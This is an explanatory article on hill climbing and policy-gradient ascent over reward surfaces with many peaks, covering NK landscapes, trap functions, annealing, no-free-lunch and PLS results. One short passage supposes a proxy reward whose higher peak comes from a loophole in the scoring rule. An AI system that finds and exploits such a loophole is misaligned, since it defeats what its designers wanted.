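# Local search and gradient ascent on reward surfaces with many peaks

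## Hill climbing, gradient ascent and reward surfaces

Local search methods look for a good solution when there are too many candidates to try them all. They start from one candidate, score some others that differ from it only slightly, move to one of them and repeat. Hill climbing, the simplest of these methods, moves only when the score improves. Gradient ascent applies the same idea in numerical settings by estimating the direction in which the score rises fastest and taking a small step that way. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from rewards, relies heavily on gradient ascent. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the policy-gradient form of it underlies many of the field's recent successes, in robotics and increasingly in large language models.

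All these methods work from scores near their current position. Course notes from UMass Amherst (2014) compare hill climbing to looking for the top of Mount Everest in thick fog and with amnesia. The climber can feel the slope underfoot but cannot see the mountain or remember the ground already covered.

### A curve with two peaks

In *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, Barto describes hill climbing as having three ingredients: a set of possible points, an objective function that scores each point, and a neighbourhood function that lists the points one simple change away from any given point. The procedure repeatedly moves to a neighbour with a higher score and stops when there is none. It may take the first improvement it finds, or compare all the neighbours and take the best.

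Suppose the point is a single number x between 0 and 10, with these scores:

| x | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 throughout |
| 2 to 4 | rises steadily from 1 to 4 |
| 4 to 6 | falls steadily from 4 to 2 |
| 6 to 9 | rises steadily from 2 to 8 |
| 9 to 9.2 | falls steadily from 8 to 0 |
| 9.2 to 10 | 0 throughout |

Let the neighbours of x be the points 0.1 to its left and right. A climber that starts at 3 walks up to 4 and stops, because 3.9 and 4.1 both score less. A point like x = 4, with no higher-scoring neighbour, is called a peak or local maximum. A climber that starts at 7 ends at 9, the global maximum. The starting points between 2 and 6 make up the basin of the lower peak, and those between 6 and 9.2 make up the basin of the higher one. MIT's *Hill Climbing Issues* (2004), a set of teaching slides with a similar sketch, calls stopping at a lower peak, as at x = 4, the "foothill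 problem".

The flat stretches are called plateaus. At x = 1 the climber compares 0.9 with 1.1 and finds the same score at both, so it has no basis for choosing a direction. Such a point technically counts as a local maximum too, but the nearby scores give the climber no direction at all, rather than the wrong one as they do at a false peak.

Whether a point is a peak also depends on the neighbourhood. If the climber could try every point up to 3.5 away, x = 4 would no longer be a peak, since x = 7.5 scores 5.

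Gradient ascent calculates each step from the slope instead of comparing neighbours: new x = old x + η × slope. With several parameters, the slope becomes the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. The number η sets the step size, and Barto warns that too large a value overshoots the top while too small a value makes progress unacceptably slow. Between 6 and 9 the slope of the curve is 2, so with η = 0.2 each step covers 0.4. From 6.5 the method climbs to 8.9, where the score is 7.8. The next step lands on 9.3, where the score and slope are both 0, so the method stops there.

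Gradient ascent has gone over a cliff, which Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, define as a direction in which returns hold steady or rise for a short distance and then drop sharply. They also caution that any maximum looks like a cliff when plotted on a large enough scale. Hill climbing with the same step of 0.4 would have stayed at 8.9, because it scores a candidate before moving, while plain gradient ascent follows the slope without checking the score first.

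A point where the slope is zero is called a stationary point. It can be a peak, the floor of a smooth valley, part of a plateau, or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. A slope of zero therefore does not prove that the method has reached a peak, though Barto's text treats it that way.

### What "no global information" means

Optimisation theory has an exact model of searching with only local information. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) trace it to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work. The search method has no formula for the function, so it submits points to an "oracle", which returns local information about each one. In *Lectures on Optimization*, Chewi (2026) distinguishes a zeroth-order oracle, which returns the score, from a first-order oracle, which returns the score and the gradient.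 Neither returns the number, location or height of other peaks. The model allows a method to submit faraway points, but local search restricts itself to nearby ones.

The climber that stopped at x = 4 has scores only for points between 3 and 4.1. A different curve that kept falling from 4.1 to 10 would have produced the same scores, so they can't establish whether 4 is the best point. Lakshmanan (2024), in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, builds on the same observation: after any finite number of queries, some other function agrees at every point tried and differs elsewhere. A guarantee therefore requires additional information about the function, such as a limit on how fast the score can change.

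Even with a limit on how fast the score can change, guaranteeing a near-best result can take many queries. Chewi considers d parameters, each between 0 and 1, and a score that changes by at most L times the largest change in any one parameter. To guarantee a result within ε of the best (for ε below L/2), any deterministic method that queries scores needs at least (L/(2ε))^d queries in the worst case, where L/(2ε) is first rounded down to a whole number. For L = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 10 queries with one parameter and 10 billion with ten. Variants of the result cover randomised methods and methods that also receive gradients.

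Finding the uphill direction takes far less computation than guaranteeing the highest point. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky wrote that the great virtue of hill climbing is that the work of finding this direction grows only about linearly with the number of parameters. The main argument for local search is that it remains practical in spaces where guaranteeing the highest point is infeasible.

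Minsky also thought that in really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all is usually a bigger obstacle than false peaks, because a small change to a parameter tends to make either no difference or a very large one. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon". Barto illustrates it with a search over lists of cooking instructions, scored by taste. Almost no random list yields anything edible, so hill climbing can improve a decent recipe but will hardly ever find one.

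A concave function has no false peaks, because it lies on or below each of its tangents (the literature mostly minimises, and so speaks of convex functions, which lie on or above theirs). That is, f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y, where ∇f is the gradient. If the gradient at x is zero, the last term disappears and f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y, so x is a global maximum. The objective in reinforcement learning is generally not concave, and *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is true even when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Still, Chewi remarks that optimisation without convexity often succeeds, and his bound concerns only the worst function in a very broad class.

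### From actions to a reward surface

A reinforcement learning task consists of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action taken, and a rule, possibly random, for which state follows. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, set it up in this way, with costs in place of rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it once produces an episode, and the return of the episode is the sum of its rewards,

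R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return, less than a reward of 9 now.

The policy depends on parameters, written θ, which may be one number or the billions of weights in a neural network. The policy class is the set of policies that some setting of θ can express. For example, a driving policy whose only parameter is a constant speed cannot slow down for a bend.

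The reward surface is the expected return J(θ) as a function of the policy parameters θ, so its height at each θ is the average return of the policy with those parameters. The curve with two peaks could be the reward surface of a policy with one parameter. The same task has a different surface for each policy class, so a peak may result from the designer's choice of parameters as much as from the task.

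A learner can estimate the height of the reward surface at a given policy only by running that policy and averaging the returns. Barto gives a biological parallel in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is increasing, so it swims for longer uphill than downhill and on the whole climbs. It never compares two places before moving, just as a reinforcement learner cannot find out the reward of a behaviour without trying it.

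### The policy gradient

The policy gradient is the gradient of expected return, ∇J(θ). Write τ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and P(τ) for its probability under the current policy. Then

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

with the sum over all possible trajectories. The return of a fixed trajectory does not depend on θ, so only P(τ) changes with the parameters:

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ).

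This sum is far too long to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ), and substituting it turns the sum into an average over trajectories that the policy itself generates:

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)].

Now P(τ) is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability π(aₜ | sₜ) for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. What remains is

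∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The gradient of expected return equals the expectation of the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits both the step that introduces the logarithm and the resulting estimator, REINFORCE, to Williams in 1992. *Quantum policy gradient algorithms* (2022) gives the same short proof for discounted returns. To estimate the gradient, a program can run the policy many times and average this product, without a model of the environment. In its basic form, the estimator weights every action in an episode by the return of the whole episode, whether or not that action helped.

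To apply the formula to a single choice, suppose action A gives a reward of 10, action B gives a reward of 5, and the policy picks A with probability p, its only parameter. Expected return is 10p + 5(1 − p), so the true slope is 5 everywhere, and raising p always increases expected return. When p = 0.01, each sample of A contributes 10 × 1/p = 1,000 to the average, and each sample of B contributes −5/(1 − p), about −5.05. Weighted by their probabilities, these contributions sum to 10 − 5 = 5, the true slope. But a batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no A. The estimate from such a batch is about −5.05, so the update makes A even less likely.

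Practical methods reduce this error by subtracting a baseline from the return. The formula in Sullivan and colleagues uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action does than the policy's average. If the baseline is the batch average, a batch that contains only B gives an estimate of exactly zero. This removes the push in the wrong direction, but the estimate still contains no information about A.

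Behaviour that the program never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, however large its reward. When p is 0.01, a bigger batch solves the problem. But when the good behaviour is a sequence of fifty unlikely actions, even the largest practical batch may not contain it, and if the policy gives it probability zero, no batch will. Policy gradient therefore has less information about nearby options than the climber on the curve, who could score both neighbours before each step.

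### Four questions about a search

To ask whether local search "works" on some task is to ask several things at once, and the answers can differ.

Whether bad peaks exist depends on the surface and the permitted steps, not on the starting point. Bhandari and Russo identify classic control problems in which the objective is not convex and yet every stationary point is globally optimal. At the other extreme, *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), which studies learning from data that another policy collected, shows that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The proof needs only one situation and deterministic rewards. It uses a softmax policy, which turns scores for the actions into probabilities, and the scores are linear in features of the actions. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. It also matters how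 high the peaks are, since even a thousand peaks would matter little if all were within 1% of the best.

Whether a climber reaches the highest peak depends on more than the surface. On the curve above, a climber with small steps and a uniformly random start reaches the top about 32% of the time, stops on the foothill 40% of the time and stays on flat ground for the rest. Random restarts would raise its chances. Bhandari and Russo analyse exact gradients and deliberately set aside exploration, the choice of parameterisation and the estimation of gradients from samples, any of which can lead to a poor result even on a surface with no bad peak. They warn that policy gradient converges poorly if its starting states do not cover the important parts of the task.

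Climbing can be slow even when a surface has only one peak. For smooth concave functions, Gasnikov and colleagues give the standard guarantee for the plain gradient method, in which the gap to the best score shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps. Guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many steps. The guaranteed gap also grows with the square of the distance from the start to the top. Without concavity, a method may be certain to reach the top eventually but take impractically long.

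The best-scoring policy may not be the one the designers wanted. Barto points out that the objective function has to express what counts as success, and in reinforcement learning somebody has to write it down. They write a proxy reward, a computed stand-in for what they want. Suppose the designers wanted the behaviour at x = 4 on the curve, and the score of 8 at x = 9 comes from a loophole in the scoring rule. The climber stuck on the foothill at x = 4 then does what they wanted, and a better search method would make the outcome worse by finding x = 9.

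## Bit strings with many peaks: how often a hill climber reaches the best one

The curve with two peaks had only one parameter, but a problem with N yes-or-no choices has N. A string of N bits records one way of making all the choices. Such a string can represent a fixed policy for a task with N states and two actions per state, with bit i giving the action in state i. The neighbours of a string are the N strings that differ from it in exactly one bit. On some reward surfaces over these strings, a short calculation gives the number of peaks or the chance that a hill climber reaches the highest one.

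### Kauffman's NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues introduced the NK model in the late 1980s to study evolution on a "fitness landscape", the biologists' counterpart of a reward surface. N is the length of the string, and K is the number of other bits that affect what each bit contributes to the score. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* gives the score as the average of N contributions,

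F(x) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N,

where fᵢ depends on bit i and on K other bits, its partners. To build a landscape, choose the partners of each bit. Then write a table for each bit, with a random number between 0 and 1 for every setting of the bit and its partners. Each table has 2^(K+1) entries, which stay fixed from then on.

Here is a small landscape with N = 3 and K = 1:

| Contribution | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
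|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1, with bit 2 as partner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bit 2, with bit 3 as partner | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bit 3, with bit 1 as partner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The string 000 scores (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6, and 111 scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. The other six strings score between 0.27 and 0.47, so 000 and 111 are both peaks. Steepest ascent, which scores all the neighbours and moves to the best, ends at 000 from four of the eight strings and at 111 from the other four. The basins depend on this rule. From 100, steepest ascent goes to 000, but a climber that accepts any improvement may step to 101 instead, and from there the only improving move is to 111.

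With K = 0, each bit has a better value whatever the other bits are, so the landscape has a single peak. Kaznatcheev (2013) points out in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that every uphill path reaches this peak in at most N steps.

With K = N − 1, flipping one bit selects a different entry in every table, so neighbouring strings have unrelated scores. A string is a peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours. Because these N + 1 scores are independent, the chance of that is 1/(N + 1), as Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*. There are 2^N strings, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 50,000 for N = 20.

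### How long climbs last and how high they end

Climbs on the K = N − 1 landscape are short. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* estimates that a walk takes a number of steps proportional to log₂ N, because each uphill move halves the number of better strings. Hwang and colleagues give ln N for a climber that picks at random among its better neighbours, or about 7 steps for N = 1,000. A random pick leaves half of the better strings on average, but the typical reduction is larger. Steepest ascent stops even sooner, after e − 1 ≈ 1.7 steps on average, regardless of string length. A climber that takes the smallest available improvement lasts for about N/2 steps.

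According to the same paper, when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, steepest ascent ends at a score of about 1 − 0.40/N, and a walk of random uphill steps ends at about 1 − 0.62/N. A score on this scale equals the share of strings that score lower. The walks depend only on how the strings rank, so these shares hold for other distributions of scores too. With N = 20, steepest ascent ends above roughly 98% of all strings, but about 21,000 strings are still better.

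As N grows, a string that outranks nearly all others scores closer to 0.5, because the NK score is an average of N random numbers and such averages cluster more tightly around 0.5. For N = 1,000, a climber taking random uphill steps ends above all but about 0.06% of strings but scores only about 0.53. The best string scores about 0.8, since among 2^1000 averages a few lie very far from the mean. *On Sexual Selection* (2021) gives the same limit for long strings, where the scores of reachable peaks approach 0.5 as K approaches N. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* calls the loss of high peaks as N increases the "complexity catastrophe".

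In simulations averaged over 100 runs per setting, *On Sexual Selection* finds more peaks at higher scores as K, the amount of interaction between bits, rises from 0 towards 8. Beyond that, the peaks that climbers typically reach get lower as K grows relative to N, the length of the string.

Hwang and colleagues show that the number of peaks also depends on which bits are partners, although Kauffman concluded from simulations that it makes almost no difference to the length of climbs whether a bit's partners are its neighbours along the string or random bits. Suppose 20 bits form four separate blocks of five, and each bit's partners are the other four in its block (K = 4). Each block has 32/6 peaks on average, so the whole string averages (32/6)⁴, or about 809. If the partners of nearly every bit are instead the same four "hub" bits, there are at most 16 peaks at any N, because each setting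 of the hubs leaves only one best setting for the rest. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, likewise found in simulations that the distribution of peaks is particularly sensitive to the choice of partners.

The best strings can also lie far apart. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, proved that when K grows in proportion to N, there are exponentially many near-best strings that differ from one another in about half their bits. Close enough to the maximum score, a climber that flips one bit at a time cannot move from one string to an equally good but very different one without losing score on the way.

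### A function designed to mislead

The tables of the NK model are random, so its false peaks arise by chance. Researchers also test search algorithms on trap functions, in which nearly every improvement leads away from the best string. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes them as adversarial tests on which local hill climbing does badly. Researchers reason that an algorithm able to solve a trap can also solve problems that are no harder, though this does not establish how common such problems are in practice. A maze can be deceptive in a similar way if the direct route towards the exit leads to a dead end.

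*Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) uses a trap on blocks of five bits. A block of five ones scores 5, and any other block scores 4 minus the number of ones:

| Ones in the block | Number of such blocks | Score | Steepest ascent ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 00000 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 00000 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 00000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 00000 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 11111 |
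| 5 | 1 | 5 | 11111 |

From a block with three ones, adding a one lowers the score to 0 and removing one raises it to 2, so the climber moves away from 11111. It reaches 11111 only if the block starts with four or five ones, which is true of 6 of the 32 possible starts. A climber that picks at random among improvements has only a 2 in 32 chance of reaching 11111 from a random start, because from four ones, one flip leads to 11111 and the other four lead to a block with three ones.

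Judging each bit on its own doesn't help either. A block averages 2 when a given bit is 0 and 1.375 when it is 1, over all settings of the other four bits. Even with four bits taken together, 0000 averages 3.5 and 1111 only 2.5, and the ones have an advantage only when all five are present.

Ten blocks joined together make a string of 50 bits, whose score is the sum of the block scores. The highest peak, all ones, scores 50. The other 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of 00000 and 11111 blocks are false peaks. Steepest ascent reaches the top only if all ten blocks start with at least four ones. The chance of this is (6/32)¹⁰, about 5.4 in 100 million, so it takes about 19 million random starts on average. The average final score is still about 41.9 out of 50.

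If the positions of the blocks are known, a search can try all 32 settings of one block while holding the others fixed, keep the best, and go on to the next. Ten blocks take 10 × 32 = 320 evaluations. Benchmarks such as those in *iBOA* (2008) therefore do not give the algorithm the positions of the blocks. According to *Optimization by Pairwise Linkage Detection, Incremental Linkage Set, and Restricted/Back Mixing* (2018), algorithms that mix parts of different strings solve the problem efficiently only if they detect the blocks and keep them intact.

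### Random restarts and simulated annealing

The simplest remedy for false peaks is to run the climber from many random starting points and keep the best result, a method called random restarts. If one climb reaches the highest peak with probability p, at least one of n climbs reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average number of climbs needed is 1/p. On the curve with two peaks, where p is about 0.32, six climbs give a 90% chance of reaching the highest peak.

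Restarts succeed eventually whenever p is above zero, but p and the maximum score are usually unknown, so it is unclear when to stop. With ten traps, 19 million climbs give only a 63% chance of reaching the best string. Each climb takes about 19 steps and scores 50 neighbours per step, for a total of roughly 18 billion evaluations. Scoring all 1.1 quadrillion strings of 50 bits would take far more, but testing the 32 settings of each five-bit trap separately would take only 320.

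Simulated annealing sometimes lets the climber go downhill. At each step it picks a random neighbour and moves there if the neighbour scores at least as well. If the neighbour scores lower by d, it moves there with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T starts high and falls gradually. At T = 1 the search accepts a loss of one point 37% of the time, and at T = 0.25 only 1.8% of the time.

To get from 00000 to 11111, a block must lose one point on each of four flips before the last flip gains five. At T = 0.5 this takes about 7,200 proposals within the block on average, or about 72,000 evaluations, since only one proposal in ten falls in any given block. In the long run at this temperature, each block spends 80% of its time at 11111, and all ten are there together about 10% of the time. The search should therefore find the best string within several hundred thousand evaluations. Restarts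 need billions because all ten blocks must start where climbing leads to 11111, whereas under annealing each block can cross at a different time.

Longer blocks remove this advantage. In a 20-bit block of the same design, the crossing requires at least nineteen losses, and at T = 0.5 the chance of accepting nineteen in a row is exp(−38), about 3 in 10¹⁷. At a much higher temperature the search accepts the losses more readily, but it then moves almost at random among a million settings.

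The probability that annealing is at a highest peak approaches 1 if the temperature T after t steps is c/ln t, where c is at least the loss needed to escape from the worst false peak. For the five-bit traps, c is 4, and T takes e¹⁶ steps, about 9 million, to fall to 0.25. For the 20-bit block, c is 19, and reaching the same temperature takes about 10³³ steps. Practical schedules cool much faster, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

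### The no-free-lunch theorem

Restarts and annealing do well on some functions and badly on others. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions.

Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. Suppose a deterministic algorithm makes m evaluations and never scores the same candidate twice. The theorem is that each possible list of m scores arises for the same number of functions from X to Y, whichever algorithm is used. This is because the algorithm and the list together determine which m candidates it tries and their scores. The other |X| − m candidates can have any scores, so exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce the list. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average over all functions from X to Y for every algorithm. Randomised algorithms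 are mixtures of deterministic ones, so the result covers them too. On this average, a method that always moves to the worst neighbour finds high scores as quickly as hill climbing does.

The objection is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all functions. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* explains a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms tie on equally likely functions from a set F if and only if F is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores of any function in it among the candidates always gives another function in the set. Sets of problems in which similar candidates tend to have similar scores are not closed, because shuffling can give similar candidates very different scores. The paper argues that important classes of real problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

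Sets of functions that are closed under permutation are also rare, and Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that they make up a negligible fraction of all possible sets. For example, there are 256 functions that score each three-bit string either 0 or 1. These functions form about 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets, of which only 511 are closed under permutation.

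Igel and Toussaint extend the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives their necessary and sufficient condition for all algorithms to perform equally well on average: any two functions with the same scores in a different arrangement must have the same probability. The NK model with K = N − 1 meets this condition if scores are rounded to finitely many values, because each string's score is an independent draw. For N = 20, every algorithm that avoids repeats needs about 524,000 evaluations on average to find the best string, half the number of strings, assuming only one string has the best score. With smaller K the condition fails, and some algorithms do better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the better ones, and hill climbing can still be a bad choice, as it is on the traps.

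### When any peak at all is hard to find

Hill climbing on a finite set always stops, because the score rises at every step, but it may take too long. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 50, as with the ten traps, a climb has at most 50 steps. If scores can take exponentially many values, counting them no longer guarantees a short climb.

David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the complexity class PLS, for polynomial local search, to study this problem. Kaznatcheev describes a problem in PLS by three algorithms. The first produces a starting candidate, the second computes a candidate's score, and the third returns a better candidate or reports that the current one is a local maximum. Each must run in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The task is to find any local maximum, even one with a low score.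 A problem is PLS-complete if it belongs to PLS and a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

A polynomial-time method can find the highest peak in the NK model when K ≤ 1, but Kaznatcheev proved that finding even one peak is PLS-complete for K ≥ 2. His proof starts from a known PLS-complete problem in which each clause concerns two bits and earns a weight if at least one of them has the required value. He adds one new bit per clause, whose contribution depends on the clause's two bits and is larger by 1 when the new bit is 1. At any peak, all the new bits are 1 and the remaining bits form a peak of the original problem. If PLS-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, as is commonly believed, then no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind finds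 a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2. Even if that belief is wrong, methods that only move uphill one bit at a time can need exponentially many steps, because some landscapes have starting strings from which every uphill path is that long.

These worst-case results concern specially built tables, so they do not contradict the short climbs on random ones. Kaznatcheev chose worst-case analysis because he saw no sound justification for any particular random distribution. He cites, as a hint that long climbs occur in nature, laboratory populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. He concedes that the bacteria might instead be moving from one easily found peak to the next.

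*The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) applies the theory of PLS to machine learning methods that learn from comparisons of similar and dissimilar items. Finding one local maximum is usually easy when a problem has no weights, but Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025) proved in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* that finding two different ones is NP-hard for several natural problems. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so even finding a second peak to compare with the first can be infeasible.

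A climber can also take a very long time to reach the top of a landscape with only one peak. Kaznatcheev adapts a result of Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó about single-peaked landscapes on which every string has an uphill path of at most N steps to the top. Even so, a climber that picks at random among its better neighbours takes, with high probability, at least exp(c·N^(1/3)) steps to get there, for some constant c > 0.

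Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built landscapes where every method restricted to uphill single flips takes exponentially many steps to reach any peak from a particular starting string. The bits form a chain of groups of eight, and each group interacts only with the groups next to it. The interactions have pathwidth three, so an algorithm can find the highest peak efficiently by working through them in order while keeping track of at most four bits at a time.

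## A two-state decision problem: when policy gradient has a bad peak and when it has none

A hill climber on bit strings changes the action in one state at a time. Policy gradient adjusts parameters, and one parameter often affects behaviour in many states. Bhandari and Russo give an example in which sharing a parameter between two states creates a bad peak, even though the policy class contains the best policy.

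### One parameter for both states

The agent is in a left state or a right state, and at each step it goes left or right. With costs restated as rewards, staying in the left state gives −1, staying in the right state gives 0, and moving between them gives −2. An agent that stays in the left state forever gets a return of −1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. One that moves right and stays there gets −2. Moving is therefore better when γ exceeds 1/2, and the best policy then goes right in both states.

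The best policy goes right in both states, so a designer might search only among policies that ignore the state. Let the single parameter θ be the probability of going right in either state, so that θ = 1 is the best policy.

Take γ = 0.9 and let episodes start in each state half the time. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ = 0.1 puts it on the scale of a reward per step. This normalised return is the average of the expected one-step rewards in the two states, weighted by the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each. Wherever the agent is now, it will be in the right state at the next step with probability θ. The first step has a weight of 0.1 and all later steps together have a weight of 0.9, so the shares of time are

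right state: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9θ = 0.05 + 0.9θ

left state: 0.95 − 0.9θ.

The expected one-step reward is −(1 − θ) − 2θ = −1 − θ in the left state and −2(1 − θ) = −2 + 2θ in the right state. Putting these together gives

J(θ) = (0.95 − 0.9θ)(−1 − θ) + (0.05 + 0.9θ)(−2 + 2θ) = −1.05 − 1.75θ + 2.7θ².

The slope of this curve is −1.75 + 5.4θ, which is zero at θ ≈ 0.32, where the return is at its minimum of about −1.33. Gradient ascent moves to θ = 1, where the return is −0.10, if it starts above that point, and to θ = 0, where the return is −1.05, if it starts below, and it stays there. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches 0 in seven steps from a start at 0.30 and reaches 1 in eight steps from a start at 0.35.

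θ = 0 is a stationary point even though the slope there is −1.75, because θ is a probability and cannot go below zero. When parameters have limits, a point is stationary if the gradient gives no uphill direction within those limits.

The valley exists because policies between the two extremes keep switching states. At θ = 1/2, the agent moves in half of its steps and loses reward each time. Raising the discount factor γ toward 1 doesn't remove the valley; it only shifts the lowest point toward θ = 1/3. More samples wouldn't help either, because the calculation already uses the exact gradient.

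### One parameter for each state

Now let the agent have a separate probability of going right in each state. The four policies that involve no randomness have these normalised returns:

| Action in the left state | Action in the right state | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | −1.05 |
| left | right | −0.50 |
| right | right | −0.10 |
| right | left | −2.00 |

There is now an uphill route from "always left" to "always right", through the policy that stays wherever it is. To see why gradient ascent takes it, consider the values of the two states under "always left". The left state is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the right state is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11. Suppose the agent goes right once and then returns to its usual policy:

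- In the right state, this is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−11) = −9.9, against −11 for going left. The gain is 1.1.
- In the left state, it is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−11) = −11.9, against −10 for staying. The loss is 1.9.

The policy gradient weights each of these differences by the share of time the agent spends in the state, which is 0.05 for the right state and 0.95 for the left. The slope is therefore 0.055 for the right state's parameter and −1.805 for the left state's. When the two states share one parameter, its slope at θ = 0 is the sum of these, −1.75, which is negative because the large loss in the left state outweighs the small gain in the right.

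With separate parameters, gradient ascent first raises the probability of staying in the right state. Leaving the left state is worse than staying there until that probability passes about 0.70. Once the agent always stays in the right state, that state has a value of 0, and leaving the left state has a value of −2, compared with −10 for staying. The second parameter then rises too.

The surface with two parameters is still not concave, because the return along its diagonal, where the parameters are equal, follows the same curve as before, including the valley. "Always left" is no longer a peak because the parameters can now move off the diagonal.

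The uphill route depends on the agent visiting the right state. If every episode starts in the left state, an agent that always goes left never reaches the right state, so the slope with respect to the right state's parameter is zero. The slope with respect to the left state's parameter is −1.9. "Always left" is therefore a bad peak again, even though each state has its own parameter.

Bhandari and Russo prove the same for a row of N states in which the agent always starts at the left end. In reward terms, the agent gets −1 per step at the left end, −2 in between and 0 at the right end. They show that "always left" is a true local optimum of this problem, whereas earlier work had found only poor policies with small but non-zero gradients. They add that many applied papers avoid the difficulty by restarting the agent from a diverse set of states.

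### Conditions that rule out bad peaks

The general theorem in Bhandari and Russo relies on a comparison with policy iteration, a classical method that computes the best policy when the rewards and transitions are known. For a policy π, let Q_π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Policy iteration repeatedly replaces π with the policy that takes the action with the highest Q_π in each state. This replacement, called policy improvement, never lowers the expected return from any state.

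A policy class is closed under policy improvement if improving any policy in the class gives another policy in the class. The class with one shared parameter is not closed. Improving "always left" gives the policy of staying in the current state, which means going left in one state and right in the other, and no value of θ produces that policy. So closure is a stronger condition than containing the best policy, but a weaker one than containing every policy.

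The theorem also has a condition on a one-step problem. Fix the current policy π and let the agent use new parameters θ′ for one step before returning to π. The value of this, averaged over the states that π visits, is

B(θ′) = Σ d_π(s) π_θ′(a | s) Q_π(s, a),

with the sum over all states and actions, where d_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s. The condition is that B has no bad stationary points as a function of θ′. This is much easier to satisfy than the same condition on J, because the consequences of later steps are already inside Q_π and don't change with θ′. In the two-state example B is a straight line, even with the shared parameter, so the example fails on closure alone.

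Finally, the starts must be exploratory, meaning that episodes sometimes start in every part of the state space that an optimal policy visits. If these conditions hold and the gradient exists, every stationary point of J is a global maximum.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient of J at θ equals the gradient of B at θ′ = θ. If θ is a stationary point of J, it is therefore also a stationary point of B. By the one-step condition, no other policy in the class does better for one step. By closure, the class contains the best one-step change, so no policy outside the class does better either. The policy therefore already takes an action with the highest Q_π at every state the agent visits. Exploratory starts ensure that the agent visits every state that matters, and a policy that no one-step change can improve at any of these states is optimal.

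A stronger version of the one-step condition also gives a rate of convergence, although the rate can be impractically slow.

### Problems that meet the conditions

Any problem with finitely many states and actions meets these conditions if the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state and episodes can start in any state. The policy class then contains every policy, so it is closed, and B is linear in the probabilities.

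This also means that a fully observed task has no false peaks under single bit flips, unlike most NK landscapes, if episodes can start in every state. Suppose a string of N bits gives the actions in N states that the agent can tell apart. If the string is not the best policy, some state has an action with a higher Q_π, and changing that one bit raises the return. False peaks become possible when states share parameters or when the agent never starts in some of them.

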